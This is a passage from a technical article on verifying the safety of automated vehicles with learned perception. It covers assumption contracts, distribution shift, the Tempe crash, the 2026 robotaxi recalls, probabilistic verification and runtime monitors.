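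Li and colleagues come close to the critics' argument when they conclude that guarantees with unstated perception conditions become brittle as circumstances change. As an example of good practice, they cite a controller that Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay designed to tolerate missing measurements. Its proof assumes that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing, which engineers can test by counting. For perception, Li and colleagues recommend stating conditions such as a minimum detection rate for safety-critical objects, then showing how the guarantee weakens as those conditions loosen. This would show whether safety declines gradually or ends abruptly.

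These shares are weaker evidence about engineering practice than about academic writing. Researchers may leave assumptions out of a paper because of page limits and still record them elsewhere. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their sample favours modelling and verification over perception and deployment, and they may have counted some assumptions about sensors and networks under their broad label for the form of the model. Researchers describing a system without a neural network also have no reason to state an assumption about one. Still, the survey establishes that a reader usually can't work out the perception assumptions of a published safety guarantee from the paper itself.

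### How use comes to differ from training

For a learned component, the most important assumption is usually that there is no distribution shift. The National Academies committee describes three causes of shift, including training data that cover part of the operating domain poorly and simulated training scenes that differ from reality. A network trained on stop signs photographed in good conditions, for instance, would have difficulty with signs in harsh ones. Developers may train on simulated scenes, often because real examples of a danger are hard to collect.

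The remaining cause is a change in how often familiar cases occur, like the move to a rainier city in the previous section. The committee's example is a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used at a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as one that serves military veterans.

Each cause needs a different repair. Developers can fill a gap in the training data once they know where it is. Checking a simulation is harder because it requires real recordings, and developers used simulation because they had too few of those. If only the mix of conditions has changed, developers can reweight the data they already have.

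None of these repairs deals fully with the new objects that appear in an open world. The committee concludes that the system itself must detect such objects and respond suitably. Detection is unreliable, partly because a network learns only the features its training task required and may represent a new object as if it were a familiar one.

Engineers can still estimate how often surprises will occur without knowing what they will be. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method that uses the number of kinds of object seen exactly once. If a fleet has recorded 10 million encounters, and 500 kinds of object appeared in only one of them, the chance that the next encounter involves a new kind is about 500 in 10 million, or 1 in 20,000. This gives a rough figure for part of P(not A). But somebody has to sort the encounters into kinds, which is impossible for those the system never noticed. The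 method also assumes that new kinds will appear about as often as they did in the past.

Detectors can do very badly on unusual objects. In 2022, Kaican Li, Kai Chen and colleagues published CODA, a collection of 1,500 real driving scenes chosen for objects that ordinary driving datasets rarely include, such as a dog crossing the street. On these scenes, standard detectors trained on large driving datasets reached an average recall of at most 12.8 percent, a score that reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how accurately it outlines them. This is not an estimate of performance on an ordinary drive, because the scenes were deliberately hard and some objects belonged to categories the detectors had never learned to report. Newer detectors may do better, although the tests of YOLOv12 described in the previous section suggested a similar weakness in fog.

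### The crash in Tempe

Accidents and recalls involving Uber, Waymo and Zoox cars show which assumptions fail on real roads. They cannot show that a proof failed, because the companies are not known to have based the safety of their cars on formal contracts.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), so it was more than 100 m away. With the reaction time and braking of the earlier example, it could have stopped in less than 40 m.

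The system classified Herzberg as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different times, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous positions when predicting her path, so it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. Uber's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The system determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, and a built-in one-second delay, meant to prevent hard braking after false alarms, used up most of that time. Uber relied on a human operator to step in, but the operator was looking at a phone. The Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

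A contract that required the sensors to report every object within 100 m would have held that night. The failed assumptions concerned later steps. They included assumptions about where people cross roads, whether an object keeps the same classification from one moment to the next, and whether a person with little to do will keep watching. People cross streets between marked crossings every day, so discovering that the first assumption was false did not require rare data.

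### The robotaxi recalls of 2026

In the United States, companies report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. Robotaxi companies own their cars, so a recall usually means new software or a restriction on where the cars may drive. Because the companies write the reports themselves, the filings are better evidence of what a company admits than of everything that happened.

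| Company and date in 2026 | Situation | What happened | Cars recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 11 and 19 April | Planned freeway works in Phoenix | Cars drove past ramp closure signs in six events | 3,871 |
| Waymo, 20 April | Flooded road with a 40 mph limit | The car slowed down but drove on | 3,791 |
| Waymo, 8 May | Police directing traffic by hand | The car stopped, drove off again and hit a vehicle | 4,488 |
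| Waymo, 18 May | Freeway works in the San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction | Same recall as Phoenix |
| Zoox, 20 June | Fire scene hidden by smoke | The car entered the scene and braked hard | 105 |
| Waymo, 1 October to 9 November | Closed freeway lanes | Eleven incidents | 4,488 |

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car on a flooded road detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and continued. The car would have met a contract guarantee that it detects floods, and it would still have driven into the water. On the same day, Waymo restricted all 3,791 cars from driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads.

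Defenders of contracts can point to this speed. A fleet operator that discovers a missing assumption can enforce it within hours, which no supplier of brakes to private motorists could do. But the new restriction also assumes that Waymo's weather controls and maps identify the roads that are likely to flood.

The freeway incidents show how hard it can be to repair an assumption permanently. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says it restricted freeway driving after the events in Phoenix until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars entered lanes under construction in the Bay Area. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the works or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second explanation would mean that two sensible requirements conflicted and the software prioritised the wrong one. Waymo restricted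 freeway driving again, updated the software and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

Waymo's cars mishandled closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's motor vehicle department called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and was still working on a remedy as of late November.

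The thirteen events in the spring happened on three days. Every car runs much the same software, so if one mishandles a road layout, the next to arrive is likely to mishandle it too. The thirteen events may therefore be evidence about only a few situations, and a calculation that treats them as independent would overstate how much Waymo learned from them.

In other cases, probably nobody had stated the assumption. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash at a junction where police were directing traffic. A robotaxi stopped at an officer's signal. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car drove forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The car behaved as if the order to stop ended once the officer was out of sight. A list of weather and road types would not have revealed that assumption.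 Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes of a freeway to hold back the traffic behind them. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes being confused on first meeting one, but slowing down and staying behind the police anyway. A human driver can respond safely without having a rule for the situation. The term P(failure given not A) in the bound is often low for people, but a developer cannot assume it is equally low for software.

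The Zoox case was different because the company had foreseen the condition, heavy smoke. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox says that its planned update will enhance an existing ability to detect it. That ability was not good enough at a fire where the emergency crew had not yet put out traffic cones. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and later reversed with a remote worker's guidance. Zoox found no similar events, but a fleet of about a hundred cars is too small to show that they are rare.

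Fires and police operations are also difficult to exclude from an operating domain. A company can keep its cars off freeways, but an emergency can occur on any street, often without warning. NHTSA has documented several cases of driverless cars entering active emergency scenes or blocking ambulances and firefighters. In a July 2026 letter to developers, it wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called the inability to handle them a functional insufficiency. A guarantee that assumes no emergency will occur would be easier to prove, but it would not apply during one.

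Failures around school buses support the claim about accuracy more than the claim about unexpected situations, because the cars did not meet a condition that had been clearly stated. A stopped bus with flashing red lights is a familiar part of traffic law, and Waymo designed its cars to stop for one. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo acknowledged that some cars set off again while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was out. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 violations and counted at least five after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations under examination occurred after the remedy.

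### What crash rates add

Recalls show which assumptions failed, but not how often those failures lead to harm. Crash rates include every accident, whether or not an assumption held, so they directly measure the probability of failure. They are also the best evidence that robotaxis can be safe despite these incidents.

Rivers notes that in September 2026 Waymo put its rate of serious crashes 95 percent below that of human drivers. In December 2025, BGR reported company figures showing 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, 80 percent fewer with any injury and 92 percent fewer involving pedestrians. For these comparisons to be sound, the human benchmark has to reflect the same cities and types of road.

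The insurer Swiss Re provided a partly independent check in a 2024 study written with Waymo staff. It compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles of driverless travel with a benchmark from Swiss Re's own records of human drivers. Waymo had nine property damage claims, compared with about 78 expected for human drivers, and two injury claims, compared with about 26. Two injury claims are too few to estimate a precise rate, but even the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval, about 6.3 claims, is 76 percent below the human figure. Liability claims leave out accidents for which nobody holds the company responsible.

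These results suggest that most failed assumptions do not lead to an accident. None of the eleven closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused a collision. If the 4,488 recalled cars are assumed, for illustration, to have driven ten hours a day on average, they had about one such incident per 160,000 hours. At that rate, no more than about one incident in 60 could cause a collision if the resulting collisions are to stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Eleven incidents without a collision are too few to show that this limit is met, because even if they were independent, the share of incidents that cause a collision could be as high as 24 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

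Proving a very low death rate would take much longer. The human rate given earlier was about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. If deaths fell by the same 95 percent as serious crashes, Waymo's rate would be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, far below the 10⁻⁷ guarantee at the start of this section. Confirming a rate that low by the 3/n rule would require about 220 million hours without a death. The same fleet, driving ten hours a day, would need about 13 years to reach that total, and its software would change many times in that period.

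Crash rates can also miss specific dangers. A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so these violations barely affect the crash rate until a car hits a child. Federal investigators are separately examining a January 2026 case in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. A car that blocks an ambulance may cause a death that never appears in the car's crash record.

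A safety record is also subject to distribution shift. Swiss Re's comparison predates Waymo's public freeway service, which began in November 2025. Millions of miles on city streets were good evidence of safety there, but they included few of the closed lanes that later led Waymo to take its cars off freeways.

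## Combining learned perception and learned control in a feedback loop

A car that steers by camera operates in a feedback loop. It takes a picture, estimates its position, steers, and takes the next picture from its new position. Each error therefore affects what the camera records next, and an error that is harmless in the middle of the lane can put the car off the road when it is near the edge of the lane. The error rate of the position estimates is not enough to determine whether the car is safe.

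Engineers can work out which perception errors the loop can tolerate, or calculate how likely it is to fail given how often each error occurs. How well either approach works depends largely on how errors follow one another in time.

### Errors that persist

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1 percent of images, and the car hits the pedestrian after ten consecutive misses. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian in all ten images is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If the detector misses the pedestrian in either all ten images or none, the probability is 10⁻².

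More generally, if r is the probability that another miss follows a miss, the probability of missing all ten images is 0.01 × r⁹.

| Probability r that another miss follows | Probability of missing all ten images |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 90% | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| 100% (fully persistent) | 10⁻² |

A 50% chance of repeating a mistake is enough to raise the risk by 15 orders of magnitude. Engineers can measure r only on continuous recordings that show the same pedestrian in many successive images.

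Persistence also matters for small errors. Suppose a car is x metres to the right of the centre of its lane, and the perception system reports x + e, where e is the error. At each step, the controller removes a tenth of the reported distance:

x_next = x − 0.1 × (x + e)

If e is always 0.5 m, the car settles 0.5 m left of the centre. If e has the same typical size but varies independently around zero, most of the errors cancel out, and the car is typically only about 0.11 m from the centre.

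### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a bound on perception errors within which the whole loop stays safe. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to derive such contracts and applies it to two simulated vehicles: a small electric car that keeps to its lane and a farm robot that drives between rows of maize.

Engineers first choose a safe set, meaning a set of states that the vehicle never leaves if its perception is perfect. In the lane example above, this could be every position within 1 m of the centre.

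They then find which errors the controller tolerates at each position. At the centre, the controller moves the car by 0.1 × e, so even an error of 10 m leaves it within the safe set. At 1 m to the right, the next position is 0.9 − 0.1 × e, which is inside the set only if e is at least −1 m. With an error of −1.5 m, the perception system would report that the car was left of the centre, and the controller would steer it further right. A single limit for the whole lane would have to be 1 m, ten times stricter than necessary at the centre.

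For the electric car, Astorga and colleagues combined the distance d from the centre, in metres, and the heading error ψ, in radians, into one measure, √(d² + ψ²). They first required that this measure never increase. That was too strict, because even a tiny perception error can make a car very close to the centre line steer slightly the wrong way. They then allowed the measure to increase as long as it stayed below 1, which still kept the car in its 4 m lane.

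The next step is to fit a bound to data. Astorga and colleagues generated 24,144 simulated images of roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn, and ran them through LaneNet, a network that detects lane markings. They divided the car's positions and headings into 40 regions. For each region, a learning algorithm proposed a formula that covered all the harmless errors in the data. A solver then searched for an error that the formula allowed but that would break the safety rule. If it found one, the algorithm proposed a new formula that excluded it. The resulting contracts are hard to write by hand. For example, one applies when the car is between 0.6 and 1.2 m left of the centre and points 6 to 9 degrees back towards it. Part of that contract limits the heading error in one direction to about 7.6 degrees.

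Finally, engineers check both parts of the argument. The solver can prove that the car stays safe as long as the network's errors stay within the contract. Engineers have to test whether the errors do stay within it, because nobody can describe mathematically which images a camera will record. Astorga and colleagues say that this part can never be proved.

When the car's speed could vary between 2.5 and 3 m/s (about 10 km/h), the researchers found contracts for all 40 regions, but in ten of them the data contained harmful errors that the contracts had to leave out. The network often failed when the car was near the edge of the road and pointed away from the centre, and the controller then drove the car off the road. For the farm robot, the researchers used 7,733 images and found contracts for all 25 regions, but the data for 11 of them contained harmful errors.

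They then tested the electric car's contracts on 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. Under the relaxed rule, the more detailed contracts correctly classified 99.9 percent of cases in regions without harmful training errors and 88.6 percent in regions with them. A harmful error outside the contract counts as correctly classified, so these scores measure how well the contracts distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones, not how often the network avoids harmful errors.

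Perception contracts have two advantages over accuracy scores. The proof allows any sequence of errors within the bound, so it covers errors that persist. It also covers every speed in the chosen range. In one test image, LaneNet detected only two of the three lanes, and the car kept its heading when it should have steered right. This was harmless at low speed but would have broken the safety rule at a higher speed. An engineer who only checked whether the slow car stayed in its lane would have missed the problem. However, a proof for a car at 10 km/h gives no assurance at 50 km/h.

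### Correcting perception during a drive

On the road, a car has only an estimate of its position, so it can't check whether the current error is within the contract's bounds. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) instead use the contract in reverse to find the set of true states that could have produced each estimate. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of those states were true. For example, if the network estimates a gap of 30 m to the car ahead, but could give the same estimate when the gap is 20 m, the controller acts as if the gap were 20 m. Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe if the set always contains the true state. They also note that other researchers have used perception contracts to verify the automated landing of a drone.

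Miao and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a car that follows another car along a lane. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 safely. With perception from two neural networks, YOLOv8n and LaneNet, it completed only nine safely, all in clear weather. With the correction, it safely completed 33 of the other 45, and these drives took only 2.8 percent longer on average than with perfect perception.

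In the remaining 12 scenarios, the true state was sometimes outside the set. The researchers had fitted the sets to about 5,000 examples from three hours of simulated driving. On test data, the sets contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time, but the proof requires 100 percent. Of the three controllers, one accounted for nine of the 12 failures and another for none. All three used the same networks and correction, so no one could have predicted that difference from the perception system's accuracy.

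### Calculating the probability of failure

A contract doesn't specify how dangerous a system becomes once an error exceeds the bound. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to calculate probabilities instead.

Much of this work uses TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that guides an aeroplane along the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the aeroplane's heading and its distance from the line. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table showing how often each true position leads to each estimate. They filled in the table using 11,108 images.

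| True position | Images | Estimated correctly | Wrongly estimated as centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25% | 38% |
| Left | 2,693 | 37% | 63% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 84% | – |
| Right | 3,304 | 66% | 34% |
| Far right | 629 | 36% | 24% |

They combined this table, and a similar one for headings, with simple models of the controller and the aeroplane. The result is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. A program can then calculate how likely the aeroplane is to move more than 8 m from the centre line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

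With the published probabilities, an aeroplane that is on the line and heading straight turns unnecessarily in about 39 percent of steps. It has about a 1 percent chance of exceeding the heading limit after two steps, mostly by turning right twice. That chance is this high partly because the model distinguishes only three headings, so two right turns in a row exceed the limit.

TaxiNet is less accurate away from the centre line, probably because its developers trained it mainly on images taken along the line. A steering mistake can therefore move the aeroplane to a position where the next estimate is more likely to be wrong. The model includes this effect, which an overall accuracy score would not show.

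But the model leaves out persistent errors, because it draws a new estimate at random at every step. This also affects a check that Păsăreanu and colleagues added, which rejects 17.9 percent of images. After a rejection the system takes another picture, and in the published model it gives up after ten rejections in a row. The chance of giving up is about 3 in 100 million if the rejections are independent, but it could be as high as 17.9 percent if the cause is fog that lasts through all ten pictures.

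Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that conditions don't change, which is a strong assumption for this network. Watson and colleagues found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 percent of bright images but only 53.87 percent of dark ones. They therefore build a separate Markov chain for each kind of light and join the chains together. If the aeroplane taxis through a bright stretch and then a dark one, then

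P(failure) = P(failure in the bright) + Σₛ P(reaches the dark in state s) × P(failure in the dark from s)

Their method can also bound the risk when nobody knows the order of the stretches in advance. The light stays the same throughout each stretch, which captures one cause of persistent errors, but the model still draws every estimate within a stretch independently.

Two other studies analysed TaxiNet without such tables. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) assumes that the network's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong and derives conditions on them that would keep the aeroplane safe. *SAVER* (2024) uses complete simulated runs, in which the aeroplane starts 5 m from the line and taxis 100 m with random noise in every pixel. Using 381 samples, the analysis found that the aeroplane had less than a 90 percent probability of getting within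 1 m of the line.

### A model for one environment, used in another

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, deal with changed conditions more directly. They replace each probability in the model with a range that reflects the limited data, then calculate the risk for the worst values in those ranges. Before using the system somewhere new, engineers collect more data there and calculate how confident they can be that the new error rates lie within the old ranges. The guarantee then combines a level of confidence that the model still applies with a minimum probability that the system succeeds if it does.

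In their main experiment, Peper and colleagues had a simulated vehicle try to come within 2 units of a target without hitting a barrier just beyond it. The verified model allowed success rates from 58 to 100 percent, and the vehicle always succeeded in the original environment. They then created shifted environments by adding a constant error to the target's estimated position. An error of 2.45 units cut the success rate to 50.5 percent, and an error of 3 units cut it to 2.5 percent. In all ten shifted environments, the check gave zero confidence that the model still applied, compared with 65 to 78 percent without a shift.

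The check recognised large shifts perfectly, but Peper and colleagues left out smaller ones because they couldn't say conclusively whether the model still covered them. On real roads, moderate shifts are probably more common and harder to notice. The check also uses the median confidence over all positions, so the model could be wrong about almost half of them, possibly including those near the barrier, without changing the result.

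### ScenicProver

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines contracts with probabilities in a different way, by proving what it can and testing the rest. If perception meets its contract with probability at least p₁, and the brakes meet theirs with probability at least p₂, then both do so with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, even if they tend to fail together.

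Their main example is an emergency braking system that measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle of the three readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees accurate readings if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees them if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the middle reading must be accurate, whatever the camera's reading is. These conditions covered 35 percent of the simulated scenes, so the tool could spend all its testing time on the other 65 percent.

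After eight hours of simulation, Vin and colleagues could guarantee that the car kept its distance in at least 94.59 percent of cases, with 99.8 percent confidence. Testing the whole system for the same time without the manufacturers' guarantees gave a minimum of 91.55 percent. For a drone flying along a wall in wind, the figures were 99.81 percent with the manufacturers' guarantees and 99.61 percent without them.

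These results improve efficiency, but the guarantees are far weaker than emergency braking requires. The brakes alone limit the first result to 99 percent, because Vin and colleagues assume only that full braking works as specified at least 99 percent of the time. The results also provide little evidence about learned perception, because the "camera" in the braking example is the true distance plus a small random error. It has no persistent errors and never fails to detect a car.

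### Learned controllers

The controllers so far have mostly been ordinary formulas, but a neural network can also choose the steering. Reachability analysis can sometimes show that such a controller is safe. A program starts with a set of possible states and calculates every state the vehicle could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for the number of steps calculated. In the lane example, if the car starts within 0.8 m of the centre and the perception error is at most 0.5 m, the car is within 0.77 m of the centre after one step and within about 0.74 m after two.

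The exact sets are usually too complicated to calculate for a neural network, so programs use slightly larger ones, and the excess can grow at every step. In 2020, Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to a small racing car whose network steered directly from laser distance measurements. The best tools could handle about 40 laser rays, while a typical scan has 1,081.

Peper and colleagues analysed a loop in which one neural network estimated a toy car's position from noisy images and another chose how to drive it up a steep hill. They proved that the car would reach the top within 200 steps with at least 99.9 percent probability. But at the two starting points they report, the car was already close to the top and near its maximum speed, so it needed only a few more steps.

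With a barrier certificate, engineers can prove a vehicle safe without calculating one step at a time. The certificate is a function of the vehicle's state that is zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. Engineers must also prove that once the function is zero or negative, it can never become positive. The vehicle then stays safe for as long as the assumptions hold. In the lane example, x² − 1 is such a function if the perception error is at most 1 m, because a car within 1 m of the centre will still be within 1 m after the next step. In 2018, Cumhur Erkan Tuncali and colleagues used simulated runs to propose a barrier certificate for a car model steered by a neural network, then verified it with a solver.

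Both methods rely on a model of how the vehicle moves. Suppose the model omits a crosswind that pushes the car 5 cm to the right at every step. According to the model, a car 1 m right of the centre with a perception error of −1 m should stay where it is, but the wind moves it to 1.05 m. If the wind and the error persist, the car ends up 1.5 m from the centre. As on the wet road, every component has met its contract. When Ivanov and colleagues ran their controllers on a real car, verification was a good guide to safe driving in surroundings that resembled the model.

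The controller's own actions can undo a guarantee in a similar way. Suppose engineers measure perception errors on drives that stay within 0.8 m of the centre and find none above 0.5 m. Further out, where they have no data, errors may reach 1.5 m. If a gust or bad steering command takes the car to 1 m, the car can then steer itself further away. TaxiNet's lower accuracy away from the centre line suggests this risk is realistic. Repeatedly retraining a learned controller increases the risk, because each new version may take the car to positions that the earlier data hardly covered.

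Engineers can reduce this problem by checking perception evenly across the whole safe set, as Astorga and colleagues did, instead of only where the car usually drives. A bound for every position remains valid however often the controller visits each one, just as a separate accuracy target for each scenario remains valid however often that scenario occurs.

### Locating faults and replacing parts

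Defenders of contracts argue that contracts are useful even when they don't prove a system safe. A test of a whole car may show only that it crashed, while contracts for its parts can show which part failed. Contracts should also make parts easier to replace. Vin and colleagues point out that any change to a system invalidates earlier tests of the whole, but if each part has a contract, engineers need to check only the parts that changed. This matters especially for learned components, which developers retrain often.

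In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta of Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), an Italian research institute, tested the argument about faults. They wrote contracts for InterFuser, a publicly available AI driver, on a simulated motorway with two other cars. The contracts required perception to place each car in the correct lane and within 2 m of its true position along the road, and required the controller to brake whenever it estimated that a car ahead was dangerously close.

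Goyal and colleagues had to adjust the contracts repeatedly to make them strict enough to prove that the car would not crash, yet loose enough for realistic behaviour in the simulator to satisfy them. At one point, the proof failed because a safe gap could become unsafe within a single time step. They completed the proof by assuming that this never happens. In the simulation, other cars cut in and violated that assumption in 146 of 288 runs.

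The car crashed in 62 of the runs. The table shows how often each contract failed at any time during a run and how often it failed in the dangerous period just before a crash.

| Contract | Runs with a violation | Crashes with a violation just before |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 169 | 58 |
| Control | 127 | 52 |
| No sudden loss of a safe gap | 146 | 0 |

The best evidence that contracts can help to find faults comes from Goyal and colleagues, who divided the controller into two parts. They found that the planner had failed to recognise a danger before 50 of the crashes. Before 45, the planner had recognised a danger but the car had failed to brake. Developers could not have learned this from the number of crashes alone.

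But the contract violations rarely pointed to a single component. Perception and control both broke their contracts before 51 of the crashes, and only eight crashes involved a violation by just one of them. Perception also broke its contract in at least 107 runs that didn't end in a crash, so a violation was a poor predictor of a crash. In three crashes, the self-driving car had kept all its contracts. Another car had hit it from behind and dragged it forward, and the researchers' definition of a crash was wrong for that case.

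The zero in the last row also means little, because the assumption holds trivially throughout the dangerous period. The assumption concerns the moment when a safe gap disappears, and the dangerous period begins only after that moment. By the study's criterion, the car had enough room to stop during the dangerous period in only one of the 62 crashes. Cars that cut in too closely may therefore have contributed to many of the crashes that the table seems to attribute to perception and control. Braking might still have prevented some of these crashes, since the cars ahead were moving.

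The evidence that components are easy to replace is more promising, though incomplete. If developers replace LaneNet, they can derive new perception contracts by running the same images through the new network. For the electric car at varying speeds, the calculations took about five hours in total. Developers could also reuse recordings from real roads, because deriving a perception contract involves comparing each estimate with the true position and doesn't require the new network to drive the car.

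Those recordings would have to be much more extensive than the mostly simulated data behind the existing contracts. To show with 95 percent confidence that a network exceeds its bound in fewer than one scene in 100,000, engineers need about 300,000 independent scenes without a violation, 12 times as many as the images Astorga and colleagues used. They also need the car's true position in every scene and enough scenes from the edge of the lane, where a car that drives well rarely goes.

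## Monitors that check whether the assumptions hold

Defenders of contracts argue that a car that can detect a failed assumption can stop relying on the guarantee before anyone gets hurt. Engineers therefore add runtime monitors, which check during operation whether an assumption or a guarantee still holds. In the wet-road example, a rain sensor that made the car slow to 44 km/h would have prevented the crash.

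How much a monitor helps depends on its detection rate d, the share of violations it catches. With a monitor, the bound on the risk of an accident becomes

P(failure) ≤ P(failure given A) + (1 − d) × P(not A) + P(alarm and failure)

Suppose again that the guarantee allows 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour and the assumption fails in one hour out of 10,000. A monitor that catches 95 percent of violations cuts the middle term from 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is still 50 times the guaranteed rate. The monitor would have to catch 99.9 percent of violations to match that rate. The last term depends on what the car does after an alarm.

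By the 3/n rule, demonstrating a 99.9 percent detection rate takes about 3,000 violations without a miss. At one violation per 10,000 hours, a fleet would have to drive 30 million hours to encounter that many. Engineers therefore have to stage most of the violations, and they can stage only those they have thought of.

### Three things a monitor can check

A monitor can check whether the system has left its operational design domain, whether an input is unlike the training data, or whether the learned component is making an error. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) builds one monitor of each kind for a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing.

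| Monitor | What it reads | What it computes | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | Aircraft position and orientation, from satellite navigation and motion sensors | Whether six values are within set ranges, such as a roll of at most 10 degrees | Inside or outside the domain |
| Unfamiliar input | The camera image | Whether its brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges is extreme compared with the training images | Familiar or unfamiliar |
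| Component error | The network's internal values for each runway it reports | Whether they lie in a box around the values from correct detections | Accept or reject |

The first two monitors can run before the network processes the image, while the third has to wait for the network's result.

The domain monitor is the easiest to verify because it applies written rules, but it can check only measured quantities. The written domain for this system requires clear daylight, but the data contain no weather records, so the monitor checks only position and orientation. Dario and colleagues added fog, blur, noise and changes in brightness to 2,212 test images. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the domain monitor could not detect these changes.

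They also found that only 64 percent of the 12,212 training images fell within the written domain, and they removed the rest before training. Otherwise, the network would have learned from many situations where it was not supposed to operate, and the "familiar" images would have included some that the domain monitor rejects.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an assumption fails in one of 10,000 checks, and a monitor catches 95 percent of the violations but also raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the other checks. In a million checks, the monitor would on average catch 95 of 100 violations and raise 9,999 false alarms, so less than 1 percent of its alarms would indicate a real violation.

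| | Assumption fails | Assumption holds |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 |

The probability that an alarm is real is 95 / (95 + 9,999), or about 0.9 percent. The monitor also misses 5 percent of the violations.

A higher detection rate barely changes this, since even a monitor that caught all 100 violations would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. Lowering the false alarm rate helps much more. With one false alarm per 10,000 checks instead of one per 100, about half the alarms would be real.

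A monitor that checks ten images a second with a 1 percent false-alarm rate raises 360 false alarms an hour. Engineers could require three alarms in a row before the car reacts. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them to one in a million checks, and the monitor would still catch 86 percent of violations on the first three images. But a low sun may trigger a false alarm in every image for a minute, and the rule would filter out few of those.

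Researchers test driving monitors at similar false-alarm rates. *EvoEye* (2026) compares monitors on Apollo, Baidu's complete driving software, with thresholds set for false-alarm rates of 1 and 5 percent. These rates are reasonable for comparing methods. In a car, they would be tolerable only if the response to an alarm were mild, such as slowing down a little, because passengers and other drivers would not accept hundreds of emergency stops an hour.

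### Leaving the operational design domain

Many limits of an operating domain are physical quantities that ordinary sensors can measure. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) presents a monitor for a car that parks itself. The monitor reads light levels, rainfall, visibility and speed, and sorts them into categories. Rain above 0.77 cm per hour, for example, counts as heavy. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities, combines these readings with information about the training data and the detector's uncertainty. It outputs a probability that the safety evidence still applies, which lets the car respond gradually as conditions get worse.

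Experts supply the initial probabilities, so the result is only as reliable as their judgement. The limits can also be learned from simulated drives, but the software may then learn quirks of the simulation. One learned rule puts fast driving in heavy rain inside the domain when visibility is at most 2.6 km, and outside it when visibility is better. This is probably such a quirk if the rule's fog variable means visibility, as it does elsewhere in the paper.

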